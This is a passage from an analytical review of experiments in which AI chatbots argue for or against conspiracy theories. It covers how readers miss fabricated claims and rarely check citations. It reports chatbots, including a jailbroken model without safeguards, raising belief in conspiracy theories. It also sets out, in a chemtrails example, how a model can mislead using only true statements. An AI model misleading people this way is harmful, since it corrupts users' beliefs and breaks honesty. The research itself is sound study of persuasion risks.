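A developer can release a capable model that mostly won't mislead people when told to, but three of the four developers in the experiment hadn't. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can also leave the truth constraint out of the instructions, choose a more compliant model, or, as the researchers did in the first experiment, use a version without safeguards.

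### Misleading people with true claims

A model required to make only true claims can still use them to mislead people. Under this constraint, GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories when it argued for them. Most of its claims across all the dialogues in which it argued for conspiracy theories were accurate.

To see how much bunking depended on false claims, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy in each of the first three experiments. In these conversations, bunking raised belief by 10.7 points with the jailbroken model, 11.5 with the standard one and 5.1 with the truth constraint. The average conversation with the standard model raised belief by 11.9 points, so its most accurate conversations were almost as effective.

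This seems to conflict with the 4-point loss under the truth constraint. If accurate bunking works nearly as well as any other kind, making the model more accurate shouldn't have weakened its arguments much. Theories with some real evidence behind them may be easier both to argue for accurately and to promote, so the most accurate conversations may have been persuasive because of their subjects. Or the truth constraint may have weakened the arguments mainly by making them more cautious, rather than more accurate. The results can't show which explanation is right, because each of these groups had only 94 to 132 conversations and the researchers didn't choose at random which conversations would be accurate.

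A chatbot could make a persuasive case for the chemtrails theory using only true statements. It could point out that aircraft release silver iodide into clouds over several American states to produce more rain or snow, that the US Army sprayed zinc cadmium sulfide over St. Louis and other cities during the Cold War, and that the CIA ran secret experiments on controlling behaviour. A reader could easily conclude that the government is now spraying people to control them. The chatbot would only have to leave out that cloud seeding is a public programme, that the Army was studying how particles spread through the air, that the CIA's experiments had nothing to do with aircraft trails, and that the trails are mostly ice crystals formed from water in the engine exhaust.

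Costello and colleagues call this a gap between local truth, the accuracy of each claim, and global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion. The gap also exists in debunking. If a participant names a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's mind-control programme, a chatbot told to argue against it could truthfully write that the agency destroyed most of the programme's files and that nobody ever developed a reliable method of mind control. A truth constraint would allow both claims, even if the participant came to doubt that the programme had existed.

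## Whether ordinary readers notice false claims

Readers seem to notice few of the false claims that chatbots make. In the experiments that measured this most directly, people whose conversation partner made more false claims were barely more likely to feel lied to. Few readers look at a chatbot's citations. If the same is true of debunking dialogues, most fabrications don't weaken the correction, because readers never find out about them.

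### Detection and suspicion

The hit rate (H) is the share of false claims that a reader doubts, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of true claims that the reader doubts. Suspicion raises both rates, so a reader detects false claims only if H is higher than F.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 5 of them false, and a reader doubts 60 percent of the false claims and 55 percent of the true ones. Doubting 3 false claims out of 5 sounds impressive, but the reader also doubts about 52 of the 95 true ones. If p is the share of claims that are false, the share of the reader's doubts that are correct is

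pH / (pH + (1 − p)F) = 3 / (3 + 52.25) ≈ 0.054

or about 1 in 18. Someone who chose which claims to doubt by drawing lots would be right 1 time in 20.

The table compares this reader with two others, and all three are invented. The last column gives each reader's chance of picking out the false claim when shown one true claim and one false one, according to the standard model psychologists use for such judgments.

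| Reader | False claims doubted | True claims doubted | Doubts that are correct | Picks the false claim from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 60% | 55% | 1 in 18 | 54% |
| Discerning | 20% | 2% | 1 in 3 | 80% |
| Cynical | 90% | 90% | 1 in 20 | 50% |

The cynical reader doubts the largest share of false claims, but doubts true claims just as often. The discerning reader misses four out of five false claims, but the claims this reader does doubt are much more likely to be false.

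Fabrications can badly weaken a correction only among discerning readers. If the chatbot replaced its 5 false claims with true ones, the discerning reader would doubt 2 claims instead of 2.9, almost a third fewer. The suspicious reader would still doubt 55, down from 55.25.

The share of doubts that are correct also depends on how many of the claims are false. If 30 percent of the chatbot's claims were false, about a third of the suspicious reader's doubts would be correct, even though the reader would be no better at spotting false claims than before. A study of detection therefore has to report both rates.

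### Whether people felt lied to

None of the persuasion experiments described so far reports these two rates. The closest evidence comes from the experiments that compared chatbots with debaters and canvassers. Participants rated their partner after the conversation, and software checked the partner's claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between a partner's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up".

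A correlation of 0.05 means that differences in accuracy account for only 0.25% of the variation in how much people felt lied to (0.05² = 0.0025). If, hypothetically, their ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, they would rate a partner whose share of inaccurate claims was one standard deviation above average only about 1 point higher for lying.

Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This is arguably the more worrying result, because participants seem to have counted false claims as things they had learned rather than ignoring them.

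Measurement errors may have made the correlation look smaller than it is. People's answers to a single question about lying are somewhat haphazard, and the automated checker makes mistakes. If these errors halved the correlation, the true one would be 0.10, which is still weak.

The question was also about dishonesty, and someone can notice an error without suspecting a lie. A participant who knew that a partner had given the wrong year for a law might have assumed the partner had misremembered it, especially since the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The correlation could therefore be low even if people noticed quite a few errors.

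Writing style could also have hidden some cases where readers noticed false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't randomly assign how accurate each partner was, and the AI models they used varied widely in accuracy. If the less accurate models also wrote in a more confident or friendly style, that style could have offset any distrust their errors caused.

### What a weak correlation can hide

A correlation across whole conversations can't show whether a reader noticed that a particular claim was false. A simple model with made-up numbers gives an idea of how often readers could be noticing false claims when the correlation is 0.05.

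Suppose half of all conversations contain 4 false claims and the other half contain 11, or roughly 10 and 30 percent of the 37 or so claims that the chatbots made in a typical conversation. Suppose also that a fifth of participants accuse the chatbot of lying regardless of what it writes, and that everyone who catches a false claim does the same. If participants had a 10 percent chance of catching each false claim, the correlation would be about 0.28, far above the one that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

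To produce a correlation of 0.05, the chance of catching each claim has to be only about 0.8 percent. But readers get several opportunities, so the chance of catching at least one false claim is higher:

1 − 0.992⁴ ≈ 3 percent, and 1 − 0.992¹¹ ≈ 8 percent

On average, about 6 percent of participants would catch a false claim. If only half of those who caught one called it a lie, the same correlation would imply a figure of about 12 percent.

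The result is therefore compatible with a small minority of readers noticing a false claim. If 6 percent of the people in a debunking dialogue noticed one and got no benefit from the correction, the average fall in belief would shrink from 20 percent to about 19 percent. The true loss would probably be smaller, since debunking chatbots make fewer false claims than in this example.

### How people rated chatbots that misled them

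In the experiments on bunking and debunking dialogues, participants rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. In the experiments with GPT-4o, they also rated the bunking chatbot's arguments as stronger. This suggests that participants did not notice its false claims, since readers who notice many false claims should think less of the chatbot that makes them.

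The share of false claims was about twice as high in bunking dialogues as in debunking dialogues in the first experiment, and about five times as high in the second. Any false claims participants noticed did not lead them to prefer the more accurate chatbot.

However, the ratings are weaker evidence than they seem about whether participants noticed false claims. The bunking chatbot confirmed what participants already suspected, and people may call a partner collaborative simply because it takes their side. Some participants could have noticed false claims and still given the bunking chatbot a better overall rating.

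Participants also rated how much new information they had read. An invented study is new to everyone, so a high rating is partly an accurate response to a chatbot that makes things up. A cleaner test would compare two chatbots that argue for the same conclusion, one with true claims and one with false ones.

### How often people check citations

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it can also make them feel that they don't need to. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 303 people recruited online in March 2024. Each participant asked ten questions of their own, read ChatGPT's answers of up to three sentences, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10.

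The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only if the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants got addresses from a web search for the text of the answer. Others got random addresses collected for other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't statistically significant, so one citation seems to have been enough to raise trust. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, citations raised trust by 0.394 points and random ones lowered it by 0.268.

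Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. The two effects imply that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with none (0.394 − 0.268), but each estimate is uncertain enough that the real difference could easily be zero.

The standard errors are also too small, because the regression treated all ten ratings from one person as independent. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.3, another made-up figure, the standard errors should be √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, times as large. The increase in trust from citations would still be statistically significant, but the decrease from random citations wouldn't.

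The decrease is hard to explain by participants noticing irrelevant citations. They could see that a citation was irrelevant only by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent. To lower the overall average by 0.268 points, they would have had to rate those answers nearly 3 points lower. The answers with random citations that participants checked had an average rating of 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Much of the decrease could be due to chance differences between the people in the two groups.

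The low rate of checking is more informative than the effect of random citations. Most people who saw random citations didn't know where they led and trusted the number in brackets. An invented reference should have the same effect on readers who don't look it up.

Even 9.8 percent probably overstates how often people examined a source. Moving the mouse over a citation number reveals only the address, so people who did this may not have read the page. Some movements may also have been accidental, which could partly explain why 58 percent of people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 25 percent of those who saw one.

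Participants who checked more citations gave lower trust ratings, but the researchers didn't randomly assign who checked. Checking a source may make people more doubtful, or people who already doubt an answer may be more likely to check. Ding and colleagues had predicted the second, since they treat checking as a sign of distrust. Testing whether checking itself lowers trust would require randomly assigning some participants to open the citations.

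Ding and colleagues also expected participants to trust the next few answers less after checking a random citation, but found no significant change. This suggests that people who come across a bad citation don't necessarily stop believing the chatbot, though the result rests on fewer than 193 checks. An irrelevant link also looks more like a technical fault than an invented study does.

People say they care about accuracy when asked. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent, and some of these people specifically wanted claims with sources. The survey was separate from Ding and colleagues' experiment, so it can't show whether the people who ask for sources are the ones who look at them. Many may want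 sources mainly as a sign that somebody could check the claims.

### Why false claims get past readers

Chatbots usually state false claims with the same confidence and the same kind of detail as true ones. Readers can still recognize a false claim if they know the subject, look the claim up, or see that it contradicts something else the chatbot wrote. Otherwise, they can only judge whether it seems plausible, which will also lead them to doubt surprising claims that are true.

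A reader who tries to check claims during the conversation soon falls behind. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a 294-word reply takes over a minute to read at a normal speed, and the next arrives less than a second after the reader answers. A 14-minute conversation contains about 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds. Checking each claim for two minutes would take about an hour and a quarter.

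The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. This explanation doesn't fit very well with how long the effects lasted. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, but five to ten months later, 14 percent of the chatbots' original effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the human persuaders' effect. The figure for humans is very imprecise, though, because so little of their effect remained.

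The same experiments suggest that people judge how much they have learned partly by how much they have read. When the researchers made the chatbots as slow and brief as debaters, ratings for argument strength and for how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. Participants had reason to feel less well informed, because the restricted chatbots made only about a third as many claims, but they seem to have counted false claims toward what they had learned.

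Fluent writing can also hide errors from people whose job is to look for them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Vale Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged chatbots' answers over three rounds of increasingly difficult tasks. They often mixed up separate qualities such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser and checking took more work, they relied more on how an answer looked and let well-written errors pass. The researchers also changed the scoring forms between rounds, so the denser material may not be the only reason.

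Numbers may be especially convincing because readers take them as a sign of care. A reader told that steel "gets much weaker" in a fire may wonder how much weaker, while one told that it loses 48.6 percent of its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit will probably assume that an engineer measured it. That assumption is usually sensible, because people rarely bother to invent a decimal place, but a language model can write one as easily as any other word. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments above compared precise numbers with vague ones.

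### What a warning might do

A general warning could make readers more suspicious without making them better at telling false claims from true ones. In a hypothetical example, a reader normally doubts 10 percent of false claims and 8 percent of true ones, and a warning raises both rates by 20 percentage points. In a conversation with 5 false claims and 95 true ones, the warning would make the reader doubt one more false claim and 19 more true ones. If the chatbot was correcting a conspiracy theory, the warning would probably do more harm than good.

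Participants in the bunking and debunking experiments received a warning of this kind in the consent statement, which said that information in the study might not be accurate. Bunking still raised belief by more than 10 points in the first two experiments. Since everyone saw the statement, these results can't show whether it had any effect, but it didn't stop people from believing false claims. People often skim consent forms, and a warning inside the conversation might work better.

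Telling people that a machine wrote a message doesn't seem to make them much more careful. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. This is consistent with the earlier finding that debunking dialogues worked equally well whether or not participants thought they were talking to a machine. Such a label doesn't identify which claims are false, so it could improve detection only by prompting readers to check for themselves.

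A warning would be more useful if it identified specific claims. If software searched for each cited study and marked the ones it couldn't find, readers would have a reason to doubt the claims that relied on them. Readers could then catch more false claims without doubting many more true ones, provided that the software seldom flagged genuine studies. But they might also assume that an unmarked claim had been verified, even if the software had checked only that the cited study existed, not whether it supported the claim.

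### Whether people would check more outside an experiment

Participants in these experiments had little reason to check anything. Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs about £12 an hour to discuss policies that other people had chosen, and the participants faced no consequences for being wrong. A person deciding whether to vaccinate a child, or one who has argued about the September 11 attacks for years, has more at stake. The researchers also point out that people who wouldn't volunteer for such conversations may respond differently.

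The chat software made checking harder too. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep participants from using AI-generated text, which also stopped them from pasting claims into a search engine. Conversations ended automatically if either side was inactive for four minutes, so a participant who left to look for a study might have returned to find the conversation over.

These obstacles can't explain all of the results. Ding and colleagues' participants asked their own questions and could see a citation's address in about a second by moving the mouse, but they did so for only one answer in ten. They had other reasons not to check, since each person earned only two dollars for a session of ten answers. But people also use chatbots at home to save time, and most wouldn't want to spend that time checking the answers. The peer reviewers who missed false references did so despite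 having expertise and a duty to look for faults.

Inattention doesn't explain the results well either. Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect some of the chatbots' effect on participants' opinions months later, and there would have been little lasting effect if participants had been clicking through without reading. Many participants must have read the claims closely enough to remember something, without noticing which ones were false.

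An experiment could measure detection directly by having a chatbot insert false claims at random points in a conversation and asking readers to mark the claims they doubt. The researchers would know which claims were false, so they could compare how often readers doubted false claims with how often they doubted true ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as 60 versus 55 percent, they would need about 1,500 judgments of false claims and 1,500 of true ones. That would take 300 readers each judging five false and five true claims, or more readers if some people doubt everything.

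Asking readers to mark doubtful claims would make them more suspicious, so the experiment would show how well people can detect false claims when they try. To find out how often people notice false claims unprompted, the researchers could give another group the same conversations without the request, leave a search engine open beside the chat, and record what people look up.

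## Whether sceptical believers catch more errors

Committed believers in a conspiracy theory have the most reason to hold a fabrication against a debunking chatbot. If they also notice far more false claims than ordinary readers do, fabrications could undo corrections among the people the corrections are meant for. The evidence so far shows that distrustful people are somewhat harder to persuade, but nobody seems to have shown they are better at telling false claims from true ones.

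### Why believers might catch more

Believers want the chatbot to be wrong, which gives them a reason to look for faults. They may also know the details of the theory, and they tend to distrust official sources, so a citation to a government agency won't reassure them. Someone who has argued about the September 11 attacks for years may know that the US agency investigating the collapses published its final report on Building 7 in 2008. If a chatbot cited a final report from 2003, that person could notice an error that most readers would miss.

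The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than is commonly assumed. He says they compare a claim with what they already believe and give more weight to good arguments than to bad ones. In 2016 he, Emmanuel Trouche and other colleagues published experiments in which people solved reasoning problems, explained their answers, and then judged explanations that supposedly came from others, one of which was secretly their own. Among participants who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer. They were more critical and more accurate when they thought the argument was someone else's.

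Participants in those experiments could find the mistake using only the problem in front of them. An invented laboratory test of steel may contain no mistake in reasoning, so even a reader who thinks hard about it can't tell that nobody ran the test. Costello and colleagues saw Mercier's work as a reason to expect true arguments to persuade better than false ones, but in their experiments, true arguments had no consistent advantage in average belief change.

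Many believers may also know less about their theory than the argument assumes. The supplement to the 2024 debunking study by Costello and colleagues includes a representative statement for each main group of theories. The participant who suspected a plot to kill President Kennedy couldn't remember which books or articles had made the case. Another, who thought the September 11 attacks were an inside job, was most convinced by "Whatever Alex Jones said" (Jones is a radio host who promotes conspiracy theories). A third, who believed the royal family killed Princess Diana, didn't know what specific evidence had led them to think so. These are single examples chosen to illustrate the theories, not to measure knowledge, but they don't suggest that the typical participant could recognize a wrong report number.

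The participant who thought the moon landings were fake was more specific, and claimed that the Van Allen belts, zones of radiation around the Earth, would have killed the astronauts. Knowing this argument wouldn't help anyone recognize an invented radiation measurement, but it would lead them to doubt the real measurements, which show that the astronauts received a survivable dose. Believers have learned many false claims about their subject, and these can make them doubt true statements.

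Sceptics may nevertheless see more fabricated references than other readers. Models invent references mostly when asked for them, so a believer who demands a source could receive a citation to a nonexistent paper that a more trusting reader would never see. The believer is probably also more likely to look it up.

### Why harsh scrutiny might not help

People examine unwelcome arguments more harshly than welcome ones. In 1996 the psychologists Kari Edwards and Edward Smith had participants judge short arguments on issues such as the death penalty. Participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, thought of more objections to them, and rated them weaker. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found the same pattern in 2006 with arguments about gun control and affirmative action. After reading a balanced set of arguments, many of their participants also held more extreme views,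 especially those who knew a lot about politics or already had strong opinions.

Neither pair of researchers tested whether the extra effort helped people find false statements. A reader who searches for objections to every unwelcome claim will also find some to true claims, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate may both rise.

Doubting unwelcome evidence isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader thinks 10 percent of the studies a debunking chatbot cites are fabricated, and that all the fabricated ones contradict the theory. Genuine studies contradict the theory 95 percent of the time if it is false and 20 percent of the time if it is true. If c is the reader's estimate of how often a genuine study would contradict the theory, the chance that a contradicting study is fabricated is

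0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9c)

For someone who is 90 percent sure the theory is true, c is 0.275 and the chance that a contradicting study is fabricated is about 29 percent. For someone who is 90 percent sure it is false, c is 0.875 and the chance is about 11 percent. Given those starting beliefs, the believer has good reason to be more suspicious. But the 29 percent applies to every contradicting study, genuine or not, so it doesn't help the believer tell which ones are fabricated.

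Later work has supported only part of this account. In 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no sign that unwelcome information strengthened people's original views. The debunking dialogues also lowered belief among people who were nearly certain of their theory, which would be hard to explain if believers rejected everything that contradicted them.

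In 2022, Cédric Batailler and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which people judged real and fake news headlines. Participants more readily accepted headlines that suited their politics, whether real or fake. Those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling real headlines from fake ones. If the same is true in conversations with a chatbot, hostility will mostly make believers suspicious of real and fabricated evidence alike, and only those who also reason carefully will detect many fabrications. Careful reasoning may help less there than with headlines, though, because an invented reference can be plausible.

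### How often believers challenge the chatbot

No published analysis of the 2024 debunking dialogues seems to count how often believers disputed a fact, asked for a source or accused the chatbot of making things up. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo analyse the transcripts, but they told it to classify only the chatbot's messages and to use the believer's replies for context. The transcripts are public, so other researchers could count these challenges.

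A count of challenges alone would mostly measure suspicion, because so few of the claims were false. The fact-checker's audit gave an upper limit of 2.3 percent. Even at that rate, a believer who was four times as likely to challenge a false claim as a true one would be right in only about one of every twelve challenges. Someone would have to check each disputed claim to find out whether the believer was right.

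Participants' explanations in *Just the facts* are the closest available substitute for direct evidence. After the first experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people whose belief had not fallen why they found the chatbot unpersuasive, and 474 gave usable responses. They complained about shallow answers and insufficient evidence, and some thought the chatbot was biased or untrustworthy. The main text doesn't report how many, if any, pointed to a specific false statement.

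People may also have complained because they weren't persuaded. A person who hasn't changed their mind and is asked why will usually come up with a reason, and bias is an easy one to give. People whose belief did fall were asked what they had found persuasive, and some criticized the chatbot anyway. Criticism appeared in 22 percent of answers from those whose belief fell by up to 20 points, and in 6 percent from those whose belief fell further. This could mean that the chatbot's faults limited how far belief fell, or that people who changed their minds more were less inclined to complain.

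Letting believers reply doesn't seem to weaken the correction. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after a single tailored message. The conversation worked at least as well even though it gave believers more claims to find fault with and three chances to object.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) classified the follow-up questions that ordinary users typed after reading a chatbot's answer. They asked for sources, links or other proof in 17.5 percent of cases and expressed doubt or disagreement in 14.5 percent. About two thirds of the doubts gave no specific reason and probably came from intuition. Only 3.5 percent of the questions pointed out a gap or contradiction between the answer and its sources, as when one person complained that none of the sources mentioned gorillas. Believers would probably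 object more often, but it isn't clear that more of their objections would be specific.

### Whether distrustful believers are harder to persuade

Believers who trust AI more tend to move further. In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues tested many other characteristics, but only trust in institutions consistently made a difference, again with more trusting people moving further. *Just the facts* combines that study's two experiments with a newer one, covering 2,594 people in all. Each additional point on a 7-point scale of trust in AI was associated with a further 2.13-point fall in belief. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, belief still fell 10.7 points more than in the control group.

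There were so few false claims that distrustful participants must have been resisting mostly accurate statements. This shows that they were suspicious, but they might still have been better than others at spotting false claims if there had been more of them.

Strength of belief had a weak, U-shaped relation to the effect in the 2024 study and no significant influence in the newer experiment. The personal importance of the theory mattered more in 2024. Among participants who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the dialogue lowered belief by only 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). In the newer experiment, belief also fell less among people who considered their theory very important (9.8 points) than among the rest (14.7 points), but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

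Another measure in *Just the facts* comes close to biased scrutiny. Before the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed that the arguments they had previously heard against their theory were weak or unconvincing. The conversation's effect was 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in agreement. But in a separate Bayesian analysis, the data were about as compatible with no relation as with one. Some of those earlier arguments may also have been weak, in which case the participants had judged them correctly.

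Two randomly assigned versions of the dialogue gave people a motive to look for faults. Belief fell by 9.1 points when participants knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds, 11.9 when they had to debate it, and 10.9 in the standard version. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Open-minded people were easier to persuade. About 12 days after the first 2024 experiment, participants completed a questionnaire on their willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence. The dialogue had lowered belief by another 3.7 points for each standard deviation increase in the score. Because the questionnaire came after the dialogue, being persuaded may have led some people to describe themselves as more open-minded. Still, the result fits the idea that a mostly accurate case is more likely to persuade people who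 weigh evidence carefully than people who dismiss it.

Talking to the chatbot can increase believers' trust in AI. In a supplementary study of 101 people, whose average belief was 88 out of 100 at the start, trust rose by 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. The study had no control group, but trust would probably have fallen if many of these believers had caught the chatbot inventing evidence.

### Who moved most in the 2026 experiments

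Costello and colleagues looked for the people who were easiest to persuade in the four experiments with bunking and debunking dialogues. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict a larger or smaller effect. With it they estimated each person's "swing", the difference between how strongly they would believe the theory after a chatbot argued for it and after one argued against it. The average swing was 17.5 points in the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 in the quarter who were easiest.

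Attitudes to AI were the strongest personal predictors of the swing, which was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation of trust in AI and 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation of AI use. It was also 1.6 points smaller for each standard deviation of education, but that result was only just significant (p = .042). Political views, religiosity, race and age made no reliable difference.

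These numbers provide little evidence about committed believers, because every participant was undecided. They also don't measure whether people noticed errors, because the researchers didn't ask whether any claim seemed false.

GPT-4o made false claims much more often when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one, so comparing the two directions could help show whether people caught those claims. Suppose one person moves 4 points less than average towards the theory but an average amount away from it, and another moves 2 points less than average in each direction. Both have a swing 4 points below average, but only the first behaves as if they had caught false claims. The researchers report that people with more trust in AI moved more readily in both directions. People with less trust therefore also resisted the mostly accurate debunking, which is more like the second person's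 pattern.

Frequent AI users are more plausible candidates for spotting fabrications, because experience may have taught them that chatbots invent things. They may also have asked a chatbot about their theory before, which would make another conversation less likely to change their minds. The overall change in belief isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### An experiment that would settle it

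No one seems to have published an experiment that tests whether believers notice a fabricated source planted in a debunking dialogue. Researchers could run one by adapting the experiment proposed for ordinary readers.

Researchers would recruit two groups who know about the same theory, one committed to it and one undecided. Each person would talk to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The chatbot would cite four genuine sources and four fabricated ones, matched for subject, age and apparent authority. During the conversation, the researchers would record every unprompted challenge and every search. Afterwards, participants would mark the sources they doubted and say why, and the researchers would then tell them which ones were fabricated.

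Comparing believers with undecided readers would then help separate the explanations:

| What sets believers apart | Fabricated sources they doubt | Genuine sources they doubt | If the chatbot supports the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motive that sharpens their reading | More | About as many | Their advantage disappears |
| Knowledge of the subject | More | About as many | Their advantage remains |
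| Suspicion alone | More | More | They doubt fewer of both |

Researchers could show each participant a fabricated source beside a genuine one and ask which was invented, since suspicion alone wouldn't help them choose.

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose believers doubt 40 percent of fabricated sources and 20 percent of genuine ones, a gap of 20 points, while undecided readers doubt 20 and 10 percent, a gap of 10. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between those gaps, the researchers would need about 510 judgments of each kind of source per group. With eight sources per conversation, half of them fabricated, that is about 130 people in each group for each side the chatbot argues. They would need more if some people are much better than others at telling fabricated sources from genuine ones.

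Recruitment would be harder. The existing studies used online survey volunteers, and *Just the facts* acknowledges that they may not include the most committed believers. Someone who runs a forum about the September 11 attacks is more likely than these volunteers to know the reports, and can ask hundreds of other members to check a citation. The researchers would need to recruit from such forums and let participants consult each other.
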